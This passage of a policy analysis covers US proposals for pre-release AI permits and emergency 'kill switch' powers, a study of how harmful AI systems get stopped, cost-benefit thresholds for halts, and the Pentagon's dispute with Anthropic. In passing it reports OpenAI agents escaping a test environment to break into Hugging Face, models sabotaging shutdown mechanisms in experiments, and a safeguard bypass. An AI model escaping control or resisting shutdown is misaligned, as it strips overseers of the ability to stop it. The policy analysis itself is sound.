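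Their later US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is milder than its reputation. It would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test.

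The bill mentions licensing only as a subject for the department's later advice, in a plan for permanent oversight that it would have to send Congress within 360 days. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Hawley's office presents the programme as a way to get "real transparency". The Senate sent the bill to a committee the day the two senators introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since.

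Anthropic's own plan also stops short of a permit. Anthropic (2026) published it as the *Advanced AI Framework* alongside Amodei's essay. Developers would publish test results and hire independent evaluators, and they could release a model unless an agency found one of four faults:

- The required reports or evaluations are missing.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
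- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the fault or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The company offers several ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter system than the one his company drafted, because an aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA approves it.

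By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a narrower draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could seek a block, by asking a federal judge in Washington.

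The word "imminent" fits poorly with the case for approval before release. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon over eighteen months, the danger might be severe without being imminent at release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would have organisations licensed by the Commerce Department assess the largest developers. The act would also let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

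Senators were also negotiating a bill in September. A draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it remains unclear what any AI legislation would look like. State precedents are discouraging for supporters of permits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law.

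### Drugs and aircraft as models for a permit

Drug approval proceeds in stages because nobody can predict from a molecule's structure everything it will do to a patient. A company starts with laboratory and animal tests, then usually gives the drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, and often to thousands before applying to sell it. The company gives the drug to more people only after the previous stage has gone well.

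Aircraft certification concentrates on the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which safety rules the aircraft must meet and how the company will show that it does, through calculations, ground tests and flights. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. A separate production certificate lets the company build copies.

One approval can cover every copy of a frontier model, as it does for an aircraft type, because the copies are identical. But aircraft designers work from detailed rules that the industry learned over decades, often from crashes, and AI developers have nothing comparable. They learn what a model can do largely by testing it, as drug companies do with drugs. This favours releasing a model in stages, first to the developer's staff, then to a small group of partners, then to the public. Developers already release some models this way, as Anthropic did with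 Mythos 5 and OpenAI with GPT-5.6. A permit law would require government approval to move from one stage to the next. However, unlike a drug trial, which includes the kind of patients who will later take the drug, a release to trusted partners doesn't include the attackers who may later use the model.

### What the law would have to specify

The main proposals differ on most of the design:

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act |
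|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Developers training above $10^{25}$ operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending | Models above $10^{26}$ operations; outside assessment for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Tester | Department of Energy | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department |
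| Standard | Taking part in the tests | No significant risk of catastrophe once safeguards are counted | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Changes needing new scrutiny | Not specified | Materially greater capability or weaker safeguards | A significant change in how the developer deploys the model |

Computing power is easy to measure before release, but it is a crude guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers will need less of it to build an equally dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to vote on any new definition. Anthropic suggests a threshold based on capabilities, which would stay useful longer but would require some testing to find out whether a model needed a permit.

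The developer's evidence would include its test results, a description of its safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the unredacted reports and use the developer's most capable models. Evaluators need to be paid, and developers will prefer lenient ones, so Anthropic's framework suggests pooling the funding and assigning highly rated evaluators at random. The FRONTIER Act would revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict, and perhaps to recommend every precaution they can think of.

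The choice of standard matters most. Anthropic's looks only at the danger, so a very useful model could fail it. The FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against risks. If $B$ is a model's expected benefit, $C$ the cost of a catastrophe and $p$ its probability, the model passes when

$$p < \frac{B}{C}$$

If a model is worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. Nobody can yet test a model and tell whether that chance is 1 percent or 4 percent, so the decision would depend largely on the evaluator's judgement.

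A permit law also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has neither, and it doesn't make clear whether the tests must finish before release. Officials could read it as allowing an indefinite wait, while a developer could claim to have complied by handing over its files. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that pressure to finish a pre-release review quickly could easily make it a rushed one.

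American drug law sets different defaults for testing and for sale. A company that applies to test a new drug on people can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. An AI law could similarly let a developer release a model to vetted partners if the agency missed its deadline, but make a general release wait for the agency's decision. The wait would sometimes deprive the public of a useful model, as slow drug approval deprives patients of useful drugs.

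### Whether a permit would be lawful

American courts accept permits for products far more readily than permits for speech. A rule that requires official permission to speak is a prior restraint, which courts usually presume unconstitutional. Developers could argue that requiring a permit to release a language model is a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher, who both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, think a permit law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the code used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss it. They see a weaker claim to protection for the resulting weights, because nobody reads trillions of them to learn an idea.

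Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected because programmers use such code to exchange ideas, but it did not extend the ruling to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher place model weights in the same category as object code. The precedent is weak because the court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the code was partly expressive but held that the government could regulate what the program did.

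The best argument against permits is that people use models to write, ask questions and learn. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model. Readers have rights too, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If an agency refused a permit, millions of people would lose a means of reading and writing before any of them had said anything harmful. A city can regulate a skyscraper's lifts without touching its architecture, but it is harder to regulate a language model's function without restricting expression, because its function is to produce language.

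Mark and Scher reply that even if this speech is protected, courts would probably accept a permit scheme with enough procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set strict requirements that officials decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling and carry the burden of proof. A permit modelled on drug approval would have trouble meeting the last requirement because it puts the burden on the applicant. However, the Court required less in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), where the permit scheme did not regulate the content of speech. The city's permits for large gatherings in parks needed only clear standards and effective court review.

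The dispute may therefore depend on what the agency tests. An agency that refuses a model because an agent built on it can break into computers unaided is regulating conduct. But if the agency refuses a model because of its answers about pathogens, the developer can say that the agency is judging content. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by not counting information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A permit that depended on a model's political answers, as China's does, would almost certainly fail in an American court.

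Mark and Scher seem right that a narrow law could survive a court challenge, though no court has ruled on one. Congress would have to pass it, because under the major questions doctrine agencies need clear congressional authority for decisions of great economic and political importance, and no existing statute clearly provides for AI permits.

### Tests cannot yet show that a model is safe

Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist. Having more evaluators would not be enough to solve the problem. When 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies from it, statisticians can put an upper limit on the death rate. If the true death rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no deaths among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 3,000 patients, $3/n$ is one in 1,000, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the true death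 rate is lower than that.

The calculation assumes that later patients will resemble those in the trial, but that assumption doesn't carry over to AI models, because attackers search for whatever the testers missed. Amazon's researchers found a bypass in Fable 5 within days of its release. The model had reportedly satisfied the Commerce Department's own testers, so a permit system would probably have approved it too.

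Supporters can reply that a permit doesn't require proof of safety. Tests are better at revealing dangerous abilities than at ruling them out, and an agency could refuse models that fail without certifying that the others are harmless. This reply is sensible, but it supports a more modest system than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Because a model that passes could still be dangerous, a regulator would also need the power to act after release. Amodei's proposal includes this power, since he says the government should be able to reverse a deployment.

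### Models change too often for permits

Developers adjust hosted models and their filters all the time, so a rule requiring approval for every change would delay safety fixes. In June, for example, Anthropic trained a better filter for Fable 5, and keeping the old one running while an agency reviewed the new one would have made little sense.

A permit law could let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and require new approval only for important changes. The FRONTIER Act gives examples of such changes, including publishing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). Anthropic's triggers for a new public report (greater capability or weaker safeguards) would also work for permits. Under them, Mythos 5 would have counted as a separate release from Fable 5, even though the underlying model was the same.

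The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong with such rules. The FAA approved it in 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in the 1960s. Late in development, Boeing gave an automatic flight-control system more power to push the nose down, and the FAA did not fully reassess it. The system contributed to two fatal crashes. An AI developer has the same incentive to describe a large change as a small one.

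Some changes happen outside the developer's control. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, cites research showing that systems gain abilities when users give a model more computing time, new tools or access to other software. Wang accepts checks before release for frontier models but wants the organisation using a system to have the final say over its high-impact actions. A bank, for example, would decide whether an AI agent may move money. Wang is promoting a control system designed for this purpose, but the concern does not depend on that product, because an agency that approves a model cannot foresee everything customers will connect it to.

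### A permit for release misses systems used only inside the developer

A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act also defines it as making a model available to others, although it would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. Toner warns that unreleased models can leak to adversaries or be misused by people inside the company.

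One answer is to require approval earlier. Nuclear regulation has separate approvals for building a reactor and for operating it, and Mark and Scher consider approval for training as well as for release. But an agency would then have to judge a model before it existed, when its developer might not know what it would be able to do.

Toner proposes that outsiders regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. Anthropic's framework moves in this direction by requiring risk reports every six months that include internal models substantially riskier than the public ones. Regular inspection covers internal models better than a release permit does. However, a developer could start using a model before anyone outside had checked it, so an inspector who found a serious danger would need the power to stop a system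 already in use.

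## The case for emergency stop powers without prior approval

Some lawmakers would let developers release AI models without a permit but give a public authority the power to halt any that turned out to be dangerous.

The main advantage of an emergency stop power is that it interrupts only the models that somebody has reason to worry about, whereas a permit requirement delays every model it covers, including the harmless ones. Officials can also act on better evidence, because some faults appear only when millions of people use a model or connect it to their own software. The disadvantage is that people may suffer harm before anyone acts.

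For an emergency power to work, officials need legal authority and evidence that a halt is justified, and somebody must have the technical means to carry it out.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the main proposal, said "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should", but he wants humans to keep the ability to control it (POLITICO, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Some supporters don't see stop powers as a substitute for checks before release. An opinion piece posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), also praises the FRONTIER Act.

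### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu cited the break-in as a reason to pass the bill, although the draft on his website is dated 13 July.

The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

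- It operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The updates could matter because the revenue test works poorly for new models. If "technology" means a particular model, the developer of a model released this June could argue that the law does not yet apply to it because it earned nothing last year.

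Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event would count:

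- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

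The last category is very broad if read literally. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files to finish a task faster might be pursuing an unintended goal. But an order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could not easily justify shutting down a whole model over a few lost files.

The bill also excludes events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other structured testing, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, but the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The bill would probably not have supported the halt of Fable 5 in June, because nobody had identified an incident caused by the bypass Amazon found. Officials could still have used export controls, which the bill does not change.

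A company that received an order would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still rely on private companies to cooperate. An inspection can reveal that a company has disobeyed the order, but the company's own engineers would have to turn the model off.

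DHS could impose fines of up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules and up to $2 million for other violations, but it would first have to give notice and offer a hearing. A company that would lose more than $20 million a day by obeying might save money by refusing, but the Attorney General could also take it to court.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is a clearer route than Anthropic had in June. But Perez notes that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

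Moran was the bill's only co-sponsor, and the House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure. In August Lieu told CNBC (2026) that Congress needed to pass it that year. It had not become law by November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### California's earlier shutdown duty

California's vetoed SB 1047 was the bill's forerunner. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too.

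Perez considers the Kill Switch Act the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already running. SB 1047 would have left more of the decision to developers, who would have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down.

A shutdown can be dangerous if, for example, a hospital or power company depends on the model, and both bills address this risk. SB 1047 directed developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but does not expressly repeat the instruction for emergency orders.

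### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied reported cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. When the models disagreed, he followed a procedure he had set beforehand, and he decided the disputed cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself.

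AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
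| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The technical cutoff, which is closest to what most people imagine as a kill switch, was the rarest. Companies acted most often. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Among the court orders, 28 were based on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights law, and 13 on private claims, such as contract.

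Perez then asked why nothing had stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible, but the legal authority for it was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. He classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision:

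| Kind of incident | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

One example of missing authority is COMPAS, an algorithm American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. Self-driving cars and robots are more typical of cases where the problem is technical. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky and drove under it. No official with a stop order could have acted in time, and the technology that might have detected the lorry did not yet exist.

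These results support stop powers in general more than they support the Kill Switch Act. Most of the 506 legal gaps involve deepfakes, fraud, biased scoring and similar harms, often from systems far too small for the bill to cover. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability addresses the gap found in agentic systems, but the evidence for that gap is thin. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

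The 340 unused stops show that having the authority and technology to stop may not be enough. Perez cites a similar problem in aviation, where pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable but do so only about 3 percent of the time.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for non-agentic systems. The study cannot show whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

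### How far to trust the figures

The two language models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91 percent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 percent, and on what could have stopped it in 60 percent. Some agreement happens by chance, so Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions, respectively. It can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 still indicates a lot of disagreement about what could have stopped the system.

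Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez chose 24 difficult or serious incidents that both models had classified the same way, rechecked them, and changed the classification in five.

The split between 506 legal gaps and 126 technical ones is the least secure of the main results. It has no agreement figure, and it depends heavily on how Perez classified gaps involving deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms. He called these gaps legal because victims lacked a remedy that worked across borders. But his method also assumed that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance, so another researcher could reasonably have called many of them technical.

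The 80 percent figure may leave out systems that someone switched off before they hurt anyone, because the database relies on people reporting harms. The definition of a stop also produces odd results. It includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but excludes a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots days after one ran into a child, on the grounds that the harm was already complete.

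The study does not show how many of the 972 systems should have been stopped. Some probably did more good than harm despite the incidents, so halting them would have been a wrongful stop.

### What forty legal and voluntary instruments require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

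Several of these apply only to a service or a customer's use of it. Under California's law, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system can keep running for everyone else.

Three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, but lets the companies operating them decide when to use it. The Commission's recall power covers a model's availability on the market. An older South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is in charge. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious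 incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension or recall.

Even so, none of the forty specifies who may authorise a system's return or what evidence that person needs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in their safety policies to delaying or withholding a dangerous model in some circumstances, but the policies include no procedure for halting one already in use.

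Governments can do more than the count suggests, because Perez left out laws that regulate older activities in which people now use AI. For instance, California suspended Cruise under its vehicle rules, and Italy stopped ChatGPT under privacy law. His survey shows that little of the law written for AI deals with halts.

### From grounding to return: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have a procedure for returning an aircraft to service after an emergency halt. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March.

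The FAA had the authority and the technical means to halt the fleet sooner. After the first crash, in October 2018, it told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. Its own analysis, which a congressional committee later published, estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. Despite considerable evidence of the danger, the FAA did not halt the fleet before the second crash, which killed 157 people.

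After the grounding, investigators and engineers examined the flight-control system, MCAS, which had relied on a single sensor. The wider problem included pilot training and certification. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors. The FAA reviewed and test-flew the modified aircraft and required new training for pilots.

The original order set no return date. The FAA's directive of November 2020 listed the work each aircraft needed "before further flight". The FAA needed proof that the danger had been removed, but it did not need to wait for the accident investigations to finish. Ethiopian investigators did not publish their final report on the second crash until December 2022.

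Fable 5 went through a similar sequence in June 2026, although no law required it:

| Stage | Boeing 737 MAX | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | FAA emergency order | Export licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| Investigation | Crash evidence and a review of the design | Amazon's findings and Anthropic's tests of other models |
| Repair | New software and pilot training | A new classifier |
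| Validation | FAA review and test flights | Examination by CAISI |
| Conditional return | Each aircraft flew again after completing the required work | Public access after Commerce lifted its controls |

The FAA published the changes it required, so airlines knew what to do and critics could ask whether they were enough. Anthropic negotiated its return in private, so outsiders could not check what was required. The Kill Switch Act would not fix this, because it covers the halt, the preservation of evidence and the check that a company has complied, but not the repair or the return.

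### Building the means to stop

Stopping an AI agent can be harder than grounding an aircraft because several companies may control different parts of the agent. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, its connections to other software, the servers running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Instructions that the agent has already sent may still take effect after the developer stops the model. A customer can shut down the agent's program, but the model remains available to everyone else.

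He wants the law to require the companies that control these points to maintain a way to stop the system and to agree on a joint plan before deployment. In an emergency, an agency could order cloud companies, hosting services and other infrastructure operators to interrupt a specified activity. The order would have to give reasons, affect other users as little as possible and expire after a short period unless the agency showed a continuing need. It would also state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that they had been met. The companies would need a way to confirm that a stop command was genuine.

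Perez argues that these controls must work without the AI system's cooperation. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. The scenarios were artificial, and the rate was about 16 percent in a separate test based on more realistic situations. Either rate is too high for a regulator to rely on telling the model to stop, and revoking the passwords and digital keys the agent uses is more dependable.

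Perez's reforms would also give the regulator more sources of evidence. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital or bank that discovers a serious incident must inform the system's provider before informing the regulator. He would have the hospital or bank inform both at once, and would give it access to the provider's test records. If such a customer submitted credible evidence, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and explain its decision by a deadline. Independent evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models.

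The remaining proposals assume that some halts will fail. Machines controlled by an AI agent would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without the AI system. The law would impose a delay on some actions, such as large payments or deletions, during which a person could still reverse them.

The duties would apply to far more companies than the Kill Switch Act would, and Perez does not estimate what they would cost. Keeping a minimum service running could be expensive for a hospital that has replaced staff with AI. But it would also make halts less harmful, so officials might be more willing to order one when it was needed.

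### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose officials fear that a model will cause a $10 billion loss. They could halt it for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, while its developer repairs it. The halt would prevent half of the loss but cost users and the company $20 million a day in lost benefits. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision depends on how the benefits lost during a halt compare with the loss it is expected to prevent.

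Let $c$ be the daily cost of the halt, $d$ its length in days, $L$ the possible loss and $e$ the share of that loss the halt would prevent. If $p$ is the probability that the loss will happen without a halt, the halt pays when

$$p > \frac{c \times d}{e \times L}$$

The halt costs $360 million ($20 million × 18) and would prevent a $5 billion loss if the danger is real. Officials should order it only if they think the probability of that loss is above 7.2 percent ($360 million ÷ $5 billion).

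This is a more detailed version of the earlier threshold for wrongful and missed stops. A wrongful stop wastes the $360 million cost of the halt, while a missed stop forgoes a saving of $4.64 billion after subtracting that cost. Dividing $360 million by the sum of the two amounts, $5 billion, again gives 7.2 percent.

The threshold moves a long way when one number changes and the others stay the same:

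| Number changed | Lower value | Threshold | Higher value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cost | $5 million | 1.8% | $50 million | 18% |
| Length of the halt | 3 days | 1.2% | 60 days | 24% |
| Share of the loss prevented | 10% | 36% | 90% | 4% |
| Possible loss | $1 billion | 72% | $100 billion | 0.72% |

If the possible loss were only $500 million, the halt would save at most $250 million and could never justify its cost.

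Officials can estimate the daily cost of a halt from how people use the model. They should count only what users lose by switching to the next best model, which may be much less than the provider's lost revenue. Companies that depend on a single model would suffer most, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests they may need a backup they can switch to immediately. Some costs can continue after the halt ends, for example if customers leave for good.

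The share of the loss prevented is harder to estimate. If attackers can use another model, as Anthropic's tests of weaker models suggested in June, a halt may prevent only 5 percent of the loss, which would raise the threshold to 72 percent. If the halted model has abilities that no other model can match, the halt may prevent nearly all of the loss.

The probability of disaster is usually the hardest number to estimate, because tests can't measure it any better after release than before. In this example, an expert who puts it at 1 percent would leave the model running and one who puts it at 15 percent would stop it, so officials could disagree about the halt even if they agreed on all the other numbers.

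A short halt can help if it gives investigators time to learn more. Suppose they can establish within three days whether the danger is real. Those days would cost $60 million, and officials would extend the halt to day 18, at a further cost of $300 million, only if investigators confirmed the danger. The halt is then worthwhile when $5{,}000p > 60 + 300p$, in millions of dollars, which lowers the threshold from 7.2 percent to about 1.3 percent. Three days is optimistic, and the answer may remain uncertain. But the calculation supports Perez's proposal that emergency orders should expire quickly unless officials can justify renewing them.

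The Kill Switch Act partly avoids the problem by requiring an incident first, since the Secretary can more easily establish that something has happened than estimate the chance that it will. This works best for dangers that come with a warning, such as a model that tries to disable its monitoring before it does serious damage. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, there may be no such warning, and the Secretary might have no covered incident to act on until at least ten people had died.

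## The case against a government veto

Permits and emergency stops both depend on officials basing their decisions on the evidence about a model. Opponents of a government veto expect politics and lobbying to influence those decisions too. They also warn that attackers could take control of a mandatory off switch, and that a country will fall behind its rivals if it halts its own developers.

### Officials may use the power against critics

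If a government can shut down a company's main product within hours, the threat alone is enough to make the company hesitate to criticise officials or refuse demands that have nothing to do with safety. Abuse would also be easy to disguise. Tests cannot prove that a model is safe, so an official who wants to stop one can always point to some remaining danger, and could ignore a similar danger in a model from a friendlier company.

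After the June order against Anthropic, the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky wrote that any startup making frontier models was now "at the mercy of the government", according to an AFP report in Japan Today. The best evidence for this fear comes from an earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

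Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Anthropic as both dangerous and essential.

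Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. In early March he issued formal designations under two procurement laws. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

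With the designation, officials used a broad security power against a developer that had publicly disagreed with them. The designation was not a halt order, since the public could still use Claude.

### Two courts on the same dispute

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts in California and Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction after finding that the company would probably prove the government had illegally retaliated against it for its speech. On 27 August, with the government's full record before her, she ruled that the government had done so.

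The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, which the government had since dropped. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was a loss of trust, which officials blamed on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing and exceeded its statutory powers. Her order permanently bars enforcement but lets the government buy its AI elsewhere, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports.

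The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in that case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, while the statute in the California case refers to an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. He found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, because the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when the company rejected a contract term.

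MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. She thought Congress had hostile or deceptive manipulation in mind, and she warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

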